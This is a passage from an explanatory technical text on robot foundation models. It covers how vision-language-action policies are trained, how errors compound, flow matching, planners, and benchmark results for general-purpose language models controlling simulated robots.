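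RT-2 learned about objects from the web, so it could pick out ones that never appeared in its robot data, but it moved only in ways it had learned from demonstrations. It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote computers and issued one to three commands a second. A gripper moving at 30 centimetres a second would travel 10 to 30 centimetres between commands, far enough to knock over a glass.

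### What the network learns to minimise

RT-2 and most later VLAs share a training objective, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, set out in its general form. Call the camera images and joint positions *o*, the written instruction *ℓ*, and the movement in the demonstration *a*. The policy π has adjustable parameters θ, and it assigns a probability to every possible movement. The *imitation loss* for one recorded moment is

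loss = −log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*).

The loss is small when the policy gives the demonstrated movement a high probability. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11, at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Each training step calculates the average loss over a batch of recorded moments and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. The network learns from the examples what an egg looks like and how hard to pull a refrigerator door, so nobody has to write these down.

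This objective scores the policy only on moments in the recordings. Skilled operators rarely miss the egg carton, so a network trained on their recordings gets few examples of a hand in the wrong place, and even fewer of how to move it back.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a robot is reaching for an egg and each movement adds half a millimetre of error. The error makes the camera's view slightly different from any in the demonstrations, so the robot's next prediction is slightly worse. Assume each movement increases the existing error by 10% before adding its own half millimetre. The table compares this robot with one that has learned to correct itself and removes 10% of the existing error each time.

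| Movements so far | Error if it grows by 10% each time | Error if it shrinks by 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 mm | 3.3 mm |
| 20 | 29 mm | 4.4 mm |
| 30 | 82 mm | 4.8 mm |

After 30 movements, the first gripper misses the egg by the width of a hand. The second makes new errors of exactly the same size as the first, but never drifts more than five millimetres. Checking and correcting can therefore matter more than precision. With plain imitation, one mistake often makes the next more likely, which the earlier dishwasher calculation did not account for.

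Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the expected total error from such mistakes can grow with the square of a task's length. In a task twice as long, the robot has twice as many chances to go off course, and about twice as many remaining steps to get wrong afterwards. One remedy is to let the robot make mistakes and have a person demonstrate the right movement from there, so the training data include recoveries.

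Errors that build up over long tasks are still a problem in 2026. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, described his team's work on tasks in which a robot walks and handles objects for three to five minutes or more. These tasks have over 20 steps, and because errors can build up at each one, it is very difficult for a robot to finish a task alone, according to 智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026).

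*Action chunks* give drift fewer opportunities to build up. The policy chooses several movements at once, and the robot carries them out before the model processes a new observation. In the example, chunks of ten movements would cut the reach from 30 decisions to three. Even if each chunk ended two millimetres off target, four times the error of a single movement, the total after three chunks would be only 6.6 millimetres. Chunks also allow a slow model to control a fast arm, since each calculation provides many movements.

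However, the robot acts on old information until the chunk ends. If the egg rolls away halfway through, the gripper closes on nothing. Designers therefore often have the robot carry out only the first part of each chunk and then plan again, which makes it react faster but loses some of the benefit of chunking.

### Turning noise into a movement

A chunk of fifty movements for a seven-jointed arm contains 350 numbers, and a model that writes them as text, one at a time, may take longer than the arm takes to move. A network could instead output all 350 at once by predicting the average of the demonstrations, but this can fail badly. If half the operators reached around the left side of a hot pan and half around the right, the average path goes straight through the pan.

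Physical Intelligence's π0, released in October 2024, avoids both problems with *flow matching*. It starts with random numbers and shifts all of them over a few steps until they form a usable chunk of movements.

To train the network, the programmer takes a demonstrated chunk *a* and a list of random numbers *z* of the same length, and blends them:

*x* = (1 − *τ*)*z* + *τa*.

Here *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The direction from the noise to the demonstration is *a* − *z*. The network receives the blend, the value of *τ*, the camera images and the instruction, and outputs a direction *v*. Its loss is the squared difference between *v* and *a* − *z*.

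For example, one number in the chunk might be 4, because the demonstration moved the gripper 4 centimetres to the left, and the random number might be −2, meaning 2 centimetres to the right. Halfway between the two, the blend is 1, and the correct direction is 4 − (−2) = 6. When the robot is working, it has no demonstration, so it relies on the network's estimate of the direction. It starts from −2 and takes ten steps, each a tenth of that estimate. If every estimate is 6, each step adds 0.6 and the number reaches 4.

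The network adjusts all 350 numbers together, so it can fit each movement to the ones before and after it. The random numbers it starts with would make the arm jerk wildly, but operators move smoothly, and the network learns to turn random numbers into movements like theirs. Different starting numbers can lead to different chunks. One chunk might take the arm to the left of the pan and another to the right, but few go through the middle, because no operator went that way.

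π0 used ten steps to produce chunks of up to 50 movements and controlled some robots at 50 movements a second. Black and colleagues explain that the numbers describing movement pass through their own set of weights, the *action expert*, which can be much smaller than the rest of the model. The large part interprets the scene and the small part does the repeated work of refining the movement.

### π0.5 names the subtask first

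"Clean the kitchen" says almost nothing about what the left gripper should do in the next second. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence published in April 2025, therefore makes its decision in two stages. From the images and the request, the model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate". It then produces a chunk of movements for that subtask. In symbols,

π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*),

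where *s* is the subtask. SayCan made a similar division, but π0.5 uses one network for both stages and can write subtasks that aren't on any list.

The movement part receives only the subtask *s*, not the original request. This simplifies its job, because picking up a plate is much the same whether the plate is going to the sink or the table. But the subtask has to include everything that matters about the request. If a resident asks for breakfast before leaving and the model writes "pick up the egg", the subtask omits the need to hurry.

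The division also lets each stage learn from different data. The model can learn movements from a robot bolted to a laboratory table, and the order of the steps from web images and a person's spoken instructions. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other robots and the web. A second phase specialised the model for household work and added the action expert.

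### Reasoning in words

In *embodied chain-of-thought*, a model writes more than a subtask before it moves. It writes the plan, the current step, where the relevant objects are in the image, and roughly which way the gripper must move. It then uses both this text and the image to choose its movement. Michał Zawalski and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and added it to OpenVLA, an openly available model. Success on their tests of unfamiliar situations rose by 28 percentage points. This took no new robot demonstrations, because other AI models had written the reasoning for the existing ones.

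A person can read the robot's reasoning steps and see, for example, that it has mistaken a lemon for an egg. But generating those steps takes time. OpenVLA normally generates seven tokens (the pieces from which a model builds text) for each movement, and the reasoning adds hundreds more. π0.5 saves time by generating subtasks less often than movements.

Google DeepMind uses both approaches in its Gemini Robotics models. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, could write short thoughts between movements, and it came with a separate planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the July 2026 version of the planner, which watches video, talks to people, chooses the next step and hands the movement to a VLA. Like Figure's System 2, it can keep planning while the robot moves.

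A planner must also recognise when a step is finished. Hansen and Xu tested this by showing frames from videos of tasks to ER 2 and asking which fifth of the task each frame came from. It was right 57.4% of the time, where guessing would score about 20%. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), which reproduces DeepMind's results, reports that the best general-purpose model in the comparison scored 46.2%. ER 2 scored 91.3% on finding the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That's accurate enough for noticing that a drawer has closed, but stopping a pour a second late can make a cup overflow.

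Another DeepMind test helps to separate failures of planning from failures of movement. ER 2 gave instructions to three controllers. Tasks succeeded 74% of the time when a person steered the robot remotely, 60% when a VLA controlled a real robot, and 43% when a VLA controlled a simulated one. About a quarter of tasks failed even with a person steering, who can make sense of a vague instruction and recover from a bad grasp, so many of those failures probably came from the planner. The success rate was 14 points lower when a VLA controlled a real robot, which suggests that movement control was a substantial problem too.

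### Predicting what will happen

A world-action model produces a robot's movement and predicts how the scene will change at the same time. Nvidia presented one, GR00T 2, in November 2026. When the robot pushes a part into a slot, GR00T 2 predicts both the arm's path and the images the camera should capture as the part goes in (易, 2026, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*). A single network generates both by starting from noise and refining it, much as π0 does for movement alone.

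This design makes ordinary video more useful for training. A film of someone cracking an egg contains no motor commands, so it has no *a* to put into the imitation loss. But it shows what happens to the egg, which a network that predicts future images can learn from. GR00T 2's training included about 403,000 hours of video from cameras worn by people and 23,500 hours of recordings of teleoperated robots. 易 reports that in a controlled comparison, average progress on 72 tasks with physical robots rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia increased the amount of human video. Progress includes credit for partly finished tasks, so these figures are not success rates.

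Prediction brings such models closer to the robot that Moravec imagined, which would rehearse a task before trying it. However, predicting one future for one movement is only part of rehearsal. The robot would also have to compare several possible movements and reject those it predicts would fail, for example by dropping an egg.

For longer jobs, Nvidia pairs GR00T 2 with a reasoning model that plans and checks the work. One such system tried to assemble each of three kinds of toy 100 times and succeeded 97 or 98 times with each kind. In another demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified items of rubbish and showed GR00T 2 where each should go. A faster version of GR00T 2, called Turbo, takes about 124 milliseconds to make each prediction, which is quick enough for many household movements if each prediction covers several of them.

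### New objects and new rooms

"Generalisation" can mean that a robot copes with a new object, a new room, a new task or a new body. For a robot that has learned to fry eggs in one kitchen, a different pan is a new object, a kitchen in another house is a new room, and making pancakes is a new task. Its software gets a new body if someone copies it to a robot with different hands. Success at one of these is fairly weak evidence of success at the others.

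New objects are the easiest of the four, since web images already show almost everything in a kitchen. Figure says its first Helix model could pick up thousands of objects it had not encountered before. But picking things up is an easy test, because many objects need much the same grasp.

A robot in a new room has to handle different objects, lighting, layout and routes between places. Black and colleagues tested the π0.5 model in homes that were not in its training data. The robot, a pair of arms on a wheeled base, put dishes in sinks, hung up towels and made beds, and some jobs took 10 to 15 minutes. The team also trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes. Performance improved steadily as the number of homes rose to about 100, where it came close to that of a model trained in the test homes. For those chores, at least, varied training data could largely replace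 preparation in each new home.

Figure ran a larger test in 2026 with Helix 2.5. Its humanoids tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 homes around San Francisco Bay where the company had collected no data, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). Figure counted 56% of trials as successes, meaning that the robot finished the whole task.

Figure tested an otherwise identical model that had not trained on its large collection of recorded human activity. That model succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 56% for the model that had. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives 9% rather than 8%. Since the robot and the tasks were the same, the recordings probably account for most of the difference.

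Helix 2.5 was tested in homes that were new to it, on chores it had been trained to do. Fox reports that it needed half as much training data for each task as a comparable behaviour of the previous model. It did well at handling unfamiliar places, but it was not tested on unfamiliar tasks, which the definition of a reasoning robot also requires. It left nearly half the jobs unfinished.

### New tasks and new bodies

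GR00T 2 provides better evidence about new tasks. Nvidia chose 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. Docca (2026, *Practice Makes Precise*) reports that the model completed 40 of them at least once with no demonstrations, but 易 reports an average success rate of 40%. If both figures come from the same trials, the robot never completed ten of the tasks and succeeded about half the time on the others.

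One demonstration of each task raised the average to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. According to 易, the five amount to less than three minutes of data. A shop or factory could easily provide five demonstrations, far fewer than the fifty that teaching a robot to fry an egg might once have required. But the improvement also shows how much the robot still depended on demonstrations, whereas a person can usually work out how to put together an unfamiliar toy from its parts.

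It is difficult to say how new the 50 tasks were. They were new to the robot, but the 403,000 hours of video may well include people doing something similar, so success on "unseen" tasks can come from having seen similar ones. The result still counts, since people also learn by watching, but a stronger test would use tasks that nobody had filmed.

Controlling a new robot body is difficult because the same instruction requires different commands for each body. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a small DeepMind model, designed to run on the robot itself, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Nvidia's method can teach a robot a task from human demonstrations, without any robot demonstrations of that task. One robot trained this way laid and wetted filter paper in a laboratory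 funnel 65% of the time, though it still needed general movement data for its own body.

A model's success rate can vary widely even between bodies it has trained on. DeepMind tested a single version of Gemini Robotics 2 on a humanoid with two types of hand and on a pair of arms with simple grippers. In the results Utomo lists, the arms with grippers succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time. The humanoid with a five-fingered hand unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of trials, but it managed to screw one in only 36% of the time and to close a ziplock bag 40% of the time. Screwing in a bulb is harder because the robot has to keep it lined up with the socket while turning it, whereas unscrewing one can be done with a sloppy grip. The humanoid also succeeded at picking things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, compared with 45.7% from the floor.

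### Company results and outside tests

The companies that built the models produced all these results, and they chose the tasks, the number of attempts and what counted as success. Companies can still provide good evidence, as when DeepMind published its 36% alongside its 92% and Figure reported the comparison that failed 92% of the time. But a single success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up.

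Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced DeepMind's next model in November. In a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or the pace of the line. The robot could have succeeded in 24 of 25 trials or 960 of 1,000, and the larger sample would justify much more confidence in the 96% figure.

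In laboratory tests, the model's success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). DeepMind evaluated more than 200 tasks, and improvements this large are unlikely to be typical.

Public benchmarks make models easier to compare by testing them on the same tasks. Docca reports that GR00T 2 ranked among the top three models of its kind on four of them, including RoboDojo, a simulated test run from the University of Hong Kong. Robotera, a Chinese robot maker, said in October that its world-action model, VPP2, ranked first on RoboDojo. The company also reported 58.5% success on physical arms without training for those tasks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026). Benchmarks become less useful once most models score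 highly on them. Utomo quotes a practitioner who said that nearly every model now scores about 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated test, so researchers can no longer use it to distinguish good models from better ones.

RoboArena tests policies on physical robots, and evaluators rather than developers choose the tasks. Researchers at seven universities began it in 2025, all using the same model of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene, writes any instruction, and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores how far each got and says which did better. A statistical method similar to chess ratings ranks the policies from these comparisons. The first round covered seven policies and more than 600 paired trials, and a variant of π0 came first.

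Developers can't prepare for the specific tasks because the evaluators invent them, and the blind comparison removes most of the temptation to favour a famous model. RoboArena tests policies on new objects, in new rooms and, to some extent, on new tasks. It doesn't test them on new bodies, because every laboratory uses the same arm, which also excludes humanoids such as Figure's. The ranking also doesn't show how good the best policy is, since a policy can come first just by failing less often than the others.

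## Can a general-purpose language model control a robot in simulation?

A VLA learns to move an arm from thousands of robot recordings. In 2026, researchers began to skip that training and ask general-purpose language models for the movements instead. They did most of this work in simulation, where failed attempts do no damage. In July, the best model in one large study completed about one in twenty kitchen tasks when it moved the arm itself. By October, a newer model was completing nearly all the tasks in tests from the same family, but it had notes made from demonstrations and many more chances to correct itself. Separating the model's contribution from the effect of the notes and extra chances takes some work.

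### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

In a study for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave twelve language models control of simulated arms, legged robots and simple machines such as a pendulum. They used four kinds of interface:

- In *direct control*, the model chooses every movement or motor force.
- In *programmatic control*, it writes a Python program, and the program controls the robot.
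- In *policy control*, it supervises a policy that somebody has already trained.
- In *reinforcement learning*, it sets up the training of a new policy, including the reward for good behaviour, and then puts that policy in charge.

Legged robots show why the interface matters. Keeping one upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but a language model took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each command, even when it answered without reasoning beforehand. The team therefore paused the simulator while the model worked. Even so, models struggled to choose motor forces one step at a time. Several did better by writing a program, which could then run at full speed. They kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

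An arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so it is a fairer test of direct control. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark on which most trained policies now score about 95%. A typical task was to put a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and it replied with seven numbers that set the end effector's next movement. Each model made 200 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, with Claude Mythos Preview the highest. Newer models got further before failing, reaching and gripping the right object more often than their predecessors.

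The team put a red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X around and query the object and distance at that point. With this small tool, Mythos Preview's success on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects contained more information but helped very little, and extra reasoning time made no major difference for any Claude model. The models seem to have known roughly what to do with the plate, but they had trouble working out exactly where it was.

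### Supervising a trained policy

Berman and colleagues also paired each language model with MolmoAct, a VLA. MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model accepted it, edited it or replaced it. Every language model did far better this way than when it controlled the arm directly, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, did worse as a supervisor than two older Claude models because it overruled good proposals too often.

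The results were different on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do. Some of the newer models recognised that its proposals were wrong, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the attempts. With only 36 attempts per model, the size of these gains is uncertain. But it makes sense that a supervisor can help more when the policy is failing, since it can do little for one that already succeeds.

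### Notes from demonstrations, and ten times the steps

OpenAI released GPT-6-Astra (Astra) on 3 September. In October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported Astra's results on twelve simulated benchmarks, covering tabletop arms, dexterous hands, a humanoid, household chores and navigation. The team gave Astra two kinds of help.

One was *in-context learning*, in which a model uses examples or notes supplied at the time of use, with no change to its weights. Before the tests for each task, Astra studied the benchmark's demonstrations, which developers also use to train ordinary policies. It then wrote itself a "knowledge package", which typically held instructions, recorded movements, reference pictures, small programs, ways to check whether a step had worked, and ways to recover if it hadn't. The team froze the package before testing and started each attempt in a new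 session, so Astra could consult its notes but had no memory of earlier attempts.

In the team's tests on four tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, adding a package raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. Astra adapted the recorded movements to the scene instead of replaying them. When lifting a ball with two hands, for example, it corrected for a work surface whose height differed by four or five centimetres from the one in the demonstrations. The notes helped less when the tests differed more from the demonstrations. One group of tasks in RoboDojo, the benchmark run from Hong Kong, has no demonstrations of its own, so Astra used a package based on the other four groups. It did worse on that group than on any other.

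The team also helped Astra by giving it more time. A benchmark normally ends an attempt after a fixed number of movements, but the team let Astra make up to ten times as many without resetting the scene. Its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9%. About three-quarters of the attempts that the normal limit would have cut short ended in success.

The 81.9% can't be fairly compared with the results of trained policies, which had only the normal step limit. Nobody knows how they would do with ten times the steps, since some might recover more often while others might keep repeating the same mistake. A comparison at normal limits is fairer, and there Astra with its notes still matched or beat the best published result on most of the benchmarks.

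Allowing more steps helped much less on long tasks. Astra had its lowest success rates on BEHAVIOR, which consists of household activities, and LHPR-VLN, a navigation test with several destinations. Allowing ten times as many steps on LHPR-VLN brought only a modest gain. The team didn't raise the step limit for BEHAVIOR, whose normal limit is already generous.

The failures suggest that persistence helps only when the robot can tell what is wrong and the mistake is reversible. In one RoboDojo task, Astra had put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on a stand. It went back to straighten one earcup, pulled the headphones off the stand, and ran out of steps before hanging them up again. In another, it judged that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, and the mug ended up on the table. When a cup tipped over and spilled, Astra stood it upright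 and kept pouring, though the liquid on the table had already ruined the attempt.

### Astra and π0.5 together

The same team tested Astra together with a trained policy, π0.5, on RoboDojo at the normal step limit. The policy had been trained further on RoboDojo itself.

| Who controls the robot | Success rate | Astra's tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 acts unchecked | 5.83% | 0.4 million |
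| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.6 million |
| Astra reviews each movement π0.5 proposes | 23.61% | 7.7 million |
| Astra reviews four proposed movements at a time | 25.83% | 2.8 million |
| Astra alone, with a knowledge package | 29.67% | 9.6 million |
| Astra with a package, reviewing two movements at a time | 54.17% | 19.3 million |

Setting subgoals for π0.5 did not help, so bad planning was probably not its main problem. π0.5 needed its movements checked, and when Astra could reject or adjust them before the arm moved, the two together did better than either alone. The opposite happened with MolmoAct on familiar tasks. The difference is probably that π0.5 was failing 93% of the time, so overruling it could rarely turn a success into a failure.

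The notes and the trained policy also seem to strengthen each other. Reviewing π0.5's proposals alone added about 10 points to Astra's score, and the notes alone added about 14. With both, Astra scored 54%, compared with the roughly 40% expected if the two gains simply added up. One plausible reason is that notes on what a good grasp looks like make it easier to spot a bad proposal.

The combination cost roughly $19 per attempt, by the team's rule of thumb that a million tokens cost about a dollar. Reviewing four movements at a time without notes cost $3. Using a trained policy can also reduce the cost. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports 50 RoboDojo attempts in which Astra controlled the robot directly and 50 in which a trained policy, π0.5, did part of the work. Astra used about 23 million tokens per attempt when it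 controlled the robot directly and about 12 million with π0.5. The Galbot Team, from a Chinese robot maker, reported a 48% success rate for the pair on the tasks it selected.

### Why gripper positions work better than joint angles

Astra's success rate was 15.56% when it told the robot where to put its gripper, but 9.72% when it had to give joint angles instead.

Geometry explains much of the difference. Imagine an arm lying flat on a table, with a shoulder, an elbow and two 30-centimetre links. If the shoulder is at angle *α* and the elbow bends by *β*, the gripper is at

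*x* = 30 cos *α* + 30 cos(*α* + *β*),
*y* = 30 sin *α* + 30 sin(*α* + *β*).

When the shoulder angle *α* is 0° and the elbow angle *β* is 90°, the gripper is 30 centimetres to the right and 30 centimetres forward. Moving it five centimetres further right requires turning the shoulder by 0.8° and the elbow by −10.4°, while moving it five centimetres further forward requires turning them by 9.6° and −10.4°. These angles would be different from any other starting position. An error of one degree at the shoulder moves the gripper about seven millimetres, enough to miss the edge of a plate.

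A model that gives joint angles has to do this trigonometry itself, and it needs the exact dimensions of the arm. Text and pictures also contain far more information about where things are than about a particular robot's elbow angles. Astra did slightly better still when it gave a direction and distance instead of the target's coordinates. It succeeded 18.06% of the time, though the gain of 2.5 points may be partly chance.

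Success also depended on how many movements Astra made per decision. Requiring four each time cut the success rate to 11.39%. Letting Astra choose between one and four raised it to 20% and cut token use by more than half. This resembles how a person reaches for an egg, moving quickly at first and slowing down for the last few centimetres.

### Nvidia's tests

Researchers at Nvidia ran their own study of Astra. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled comparison of robot agents, identifies the study as *Astranomy*. According to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), they gave the model three roles: generating the robot's actions directly, working as an agent with tools and a continuous record of what had happened, and supervising a specialised model. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time in the direct role and 74.8% as an agent using OpenAI's Codex software.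 Its success as an agent hardly changed when the instructions were vague, which matters for a robot that takes requests from ordinary people.

*OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) compares the 74.8% with 51.0% for specialised robot models. The 51.0% is the score on Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard of Lakeside, the best of the models trained for robotics. π0.5 scored 28.0%.

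RoboLab comes with no demonstrations from which Astra could prepare notes, so it is a cleaner test of general ability than most. Scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a general-purpose model to a robot's cameras, tools and commands. With a different harness, the October team got 57.1% from the same model on RoboLab, and 69.2% with ten times the steps. By 5 December, a system called AMP1, in which a language model controls the arm through Python code, led the leaderboard with 86.0%. On the most complex tasks, AMP1 succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 42.4% for Lakeside. However, AMP1 receives depth measurements that Lakeside doesn't.

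According to Nvidia, policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab as they do in RoboArena, which uses physical arms. That is a good reason to take RoboLab seriously, although a language model that needs the simulation to pause while it computes its next action could rank several places lower on a physical arm.

In another Nvidia project, ASPIRE, an agent practises by writing a control program, running it, checking the recorded images and collisions for what went wrong, and repairing the program. It stores whatever works in a library of skills. Jim Fan's team put Astra into ASPIRE on the day of its release. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that by the next day it had reached 99% on the 80 tasks of LIBERO-Pro and 100% on two tasks from BEHAVIOR. The two BEHAVIOR tasks are a small, chosen sample, so that score doesn't contradict the October team's poor results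 on the full set of household activities.

### A simulated humanoid

Most of these tests use robot arms, but Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) has language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practises a task five times, each in a new scene, and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then makes ten scored attempts in rooms it hasn't seen, with different lighting, layouts and details.

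GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model in the October study, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol completed 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt.

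The models did badly at housework. They left the dish in the dishwasher rack in only five of 90 attempts, and no laundry attempt ended with an item in the washing machine. But Figure's trained humanoid emptied and reloaded a whole dishwasher in its company video. Reasoning beforehand is less useful for handling a sock, which changes shape whenever the hand touches it, than for playing the piano or using an abacus. Those have rigid keys and beads in fixed places, so a finger only has to push in the right spot once the model has worked out the answer.

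The Galbot Team found a similar division. When ready-made controllers kept the humanoid balanced, Astra beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 whole-body tasks. It struggled to turn an object within a robot hand, which depends on coordinating several fingers at once.

### The same model, from 8.5% to 81.9%

By December, several teams had tested GPT-6-Astra on RoboDojo, and their results differ by almost a factor of ten.

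*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) gave Astra no demonstrations and had it move the end effector directly. Astra scored 22.48%, just ahead of the best trained policy, DM0.5, at 19.34%. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) was stricter. Astra wrote code to control the robot with only the task description and the documentation for the robot's interface, and could run code at most 100 times. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes Auriga, a set-up that gives Astra more help. Astra can write programs, preview each path before the arm moves, and rely on software that stops the arm if it strays. Without the programs, Auriga succeeded on 19 of 30 cases it had previously completed.

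| Set-up | GPT-6-Astra's success rate on RoboDojo |
|---|---|
| Code, with interface documentation only (*EmbodiedEvo*) | 8.50% |
| Direct control, October team | 15.56% |
| Direct control (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*) | 22.48% |
| Direct control with notes from demonstrations, October team | 29.67% |
| Programs, previews and automatic stops (Auriga) | 57.74% |
| Notes and ten times the steps, October team | 81.9% |

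The teams didn't all use the same tasks, so small gaps in the table mean little. The large gaps come mostly from what the model was given to work with. One failure in *EmbodiedEvo* shows how a step limit can hide ability. Playing noughts and crosses, Astra needed a third of the 1,100 movements it was allowed to pick up its first ring. It had found a grasp that worked, but it started the next attempt without that knowledge.

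Astra's narrow lead over DM0.5 also conceals large differences between tasks. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Astra led on tasks with unfamiliar conditions or no fixed procedure, and trailed on precise work, long jobs and tasks that require memory. It never succeeded on some tasks that the trained policies often completed. But its weakness on memory tasks did not appear on a different benchmark, which consists entirely of such tasks. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra completed 737 of 800 attempts, or 92.1%, compared with 60.8% for the best trained policy on the leaderboard and 90.5% for people using a different interface. The researchers caution that these are comparisons of whole systems.

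The Anthropic study and the October study are equally hard to compare, because they tested different models and Anthropic's had no notes and no tenfold limit. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a more comparable test, in which six leading models attempted LIBERO's ten longer tasks with one gripper command per turn and no ready-made skills. They scored between 0% and 44%, with Astra scoring highest. The rise from 5.5% in July to 44% in the autumn is a better estimate of the improvement under direct control than the rise from 5.5% to nearly 100%, although the tasks and settings still weren't identical.

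### A world that waits

Most of these simulators pause while the model computes. RoboDojo's normal limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement. Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes per attempt, so the simulation was paused for at least 40 times as long as it ran. With the tenfold limit, an average attempt took more than three hours.

For many tasks, the pause changes little except the cost. A plate stays where it is whether the model takes a second or an hour, and Berman and colleagues didn't pause their simulator for the arm. Pausing therefore can't explain why Astra did so much better on LIBERO than the models in July. The pause does matter when objects or people would otherwise move or change while the model computes, and it gives slow models an advantage when they are ranked against fast ones. A trained policy that computes its next movement in a tenth of a second could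 do in real time what it did in the simulator, but Astra at its October speed could not.

Failed attempts in simulation also do no physical damage. Much of the gain from the tenfold limit came from trying again, and a simulated gripper can do so repeatedly without overheating.

These results support the limited conclusion that, given time and a suitable harness, a general-purpose model can work out and carry out many physical tasks that nobody trained it to do. A year earlier, it would have been reasonable to doubt this. A separate question is how much of this ability remains when time keeps passing while the model thinks.

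### Why did the scores jump?

The harness can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% in the same test where Astra scored 22.48%. Something about the model had changed, and there are at least three accounts of what.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, links the improvement to spatial reasoning. OpenAI's launch videos showed Astra building 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission, which made people wonder whether it could control robots too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as the company's best model at using a computer. Using a computer resembles moving a robot arm, because in both tasks the model looks at an image, picks a precise point, acts there, and looks again to check the result. This account fits Anthropic's experiment with the red X, in which help with locating objects raised success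 more than fivefold.

Another possible explanation is the ability to learn from mistakes. Berman and colleagues found that newer Claude models were hardly better than older ones on their first try at simple control problems, but improved much more on later tries. Astra's gains from extra steps and ASPIRE's gains from repairing its own programs fit this explanation.

Neither ability had to improve enormously. Suppose a task has five stages, such as finding the plate, reaching it, gripping it, carrying it and putting it down. If a model gets through each stage 40% of the time, it completes the task 1% of the time. If it gets through each stage 75% of the time, it completes the task 24% of the time. That increase is close to the one from GPT-5.5 to Astra. Progress through the early stages, which Anthropic had already seen in July, can barely change the success rate at first, before the rate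 rises sharply.

The third explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra on robot data. *JustRUA* describes this line of work as using models with "no robot training at all", but researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect the model's training data. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had rebuilt a humanoid laboratory in San Francisco and collected a lot of data there. AI companies have reportedly bought robot data as well. LIBERO and its demonstrations have also been public since 2023, so any recent model's training data may include them. It is less likely to include RoboDojo, which its developers published only in July 2026.

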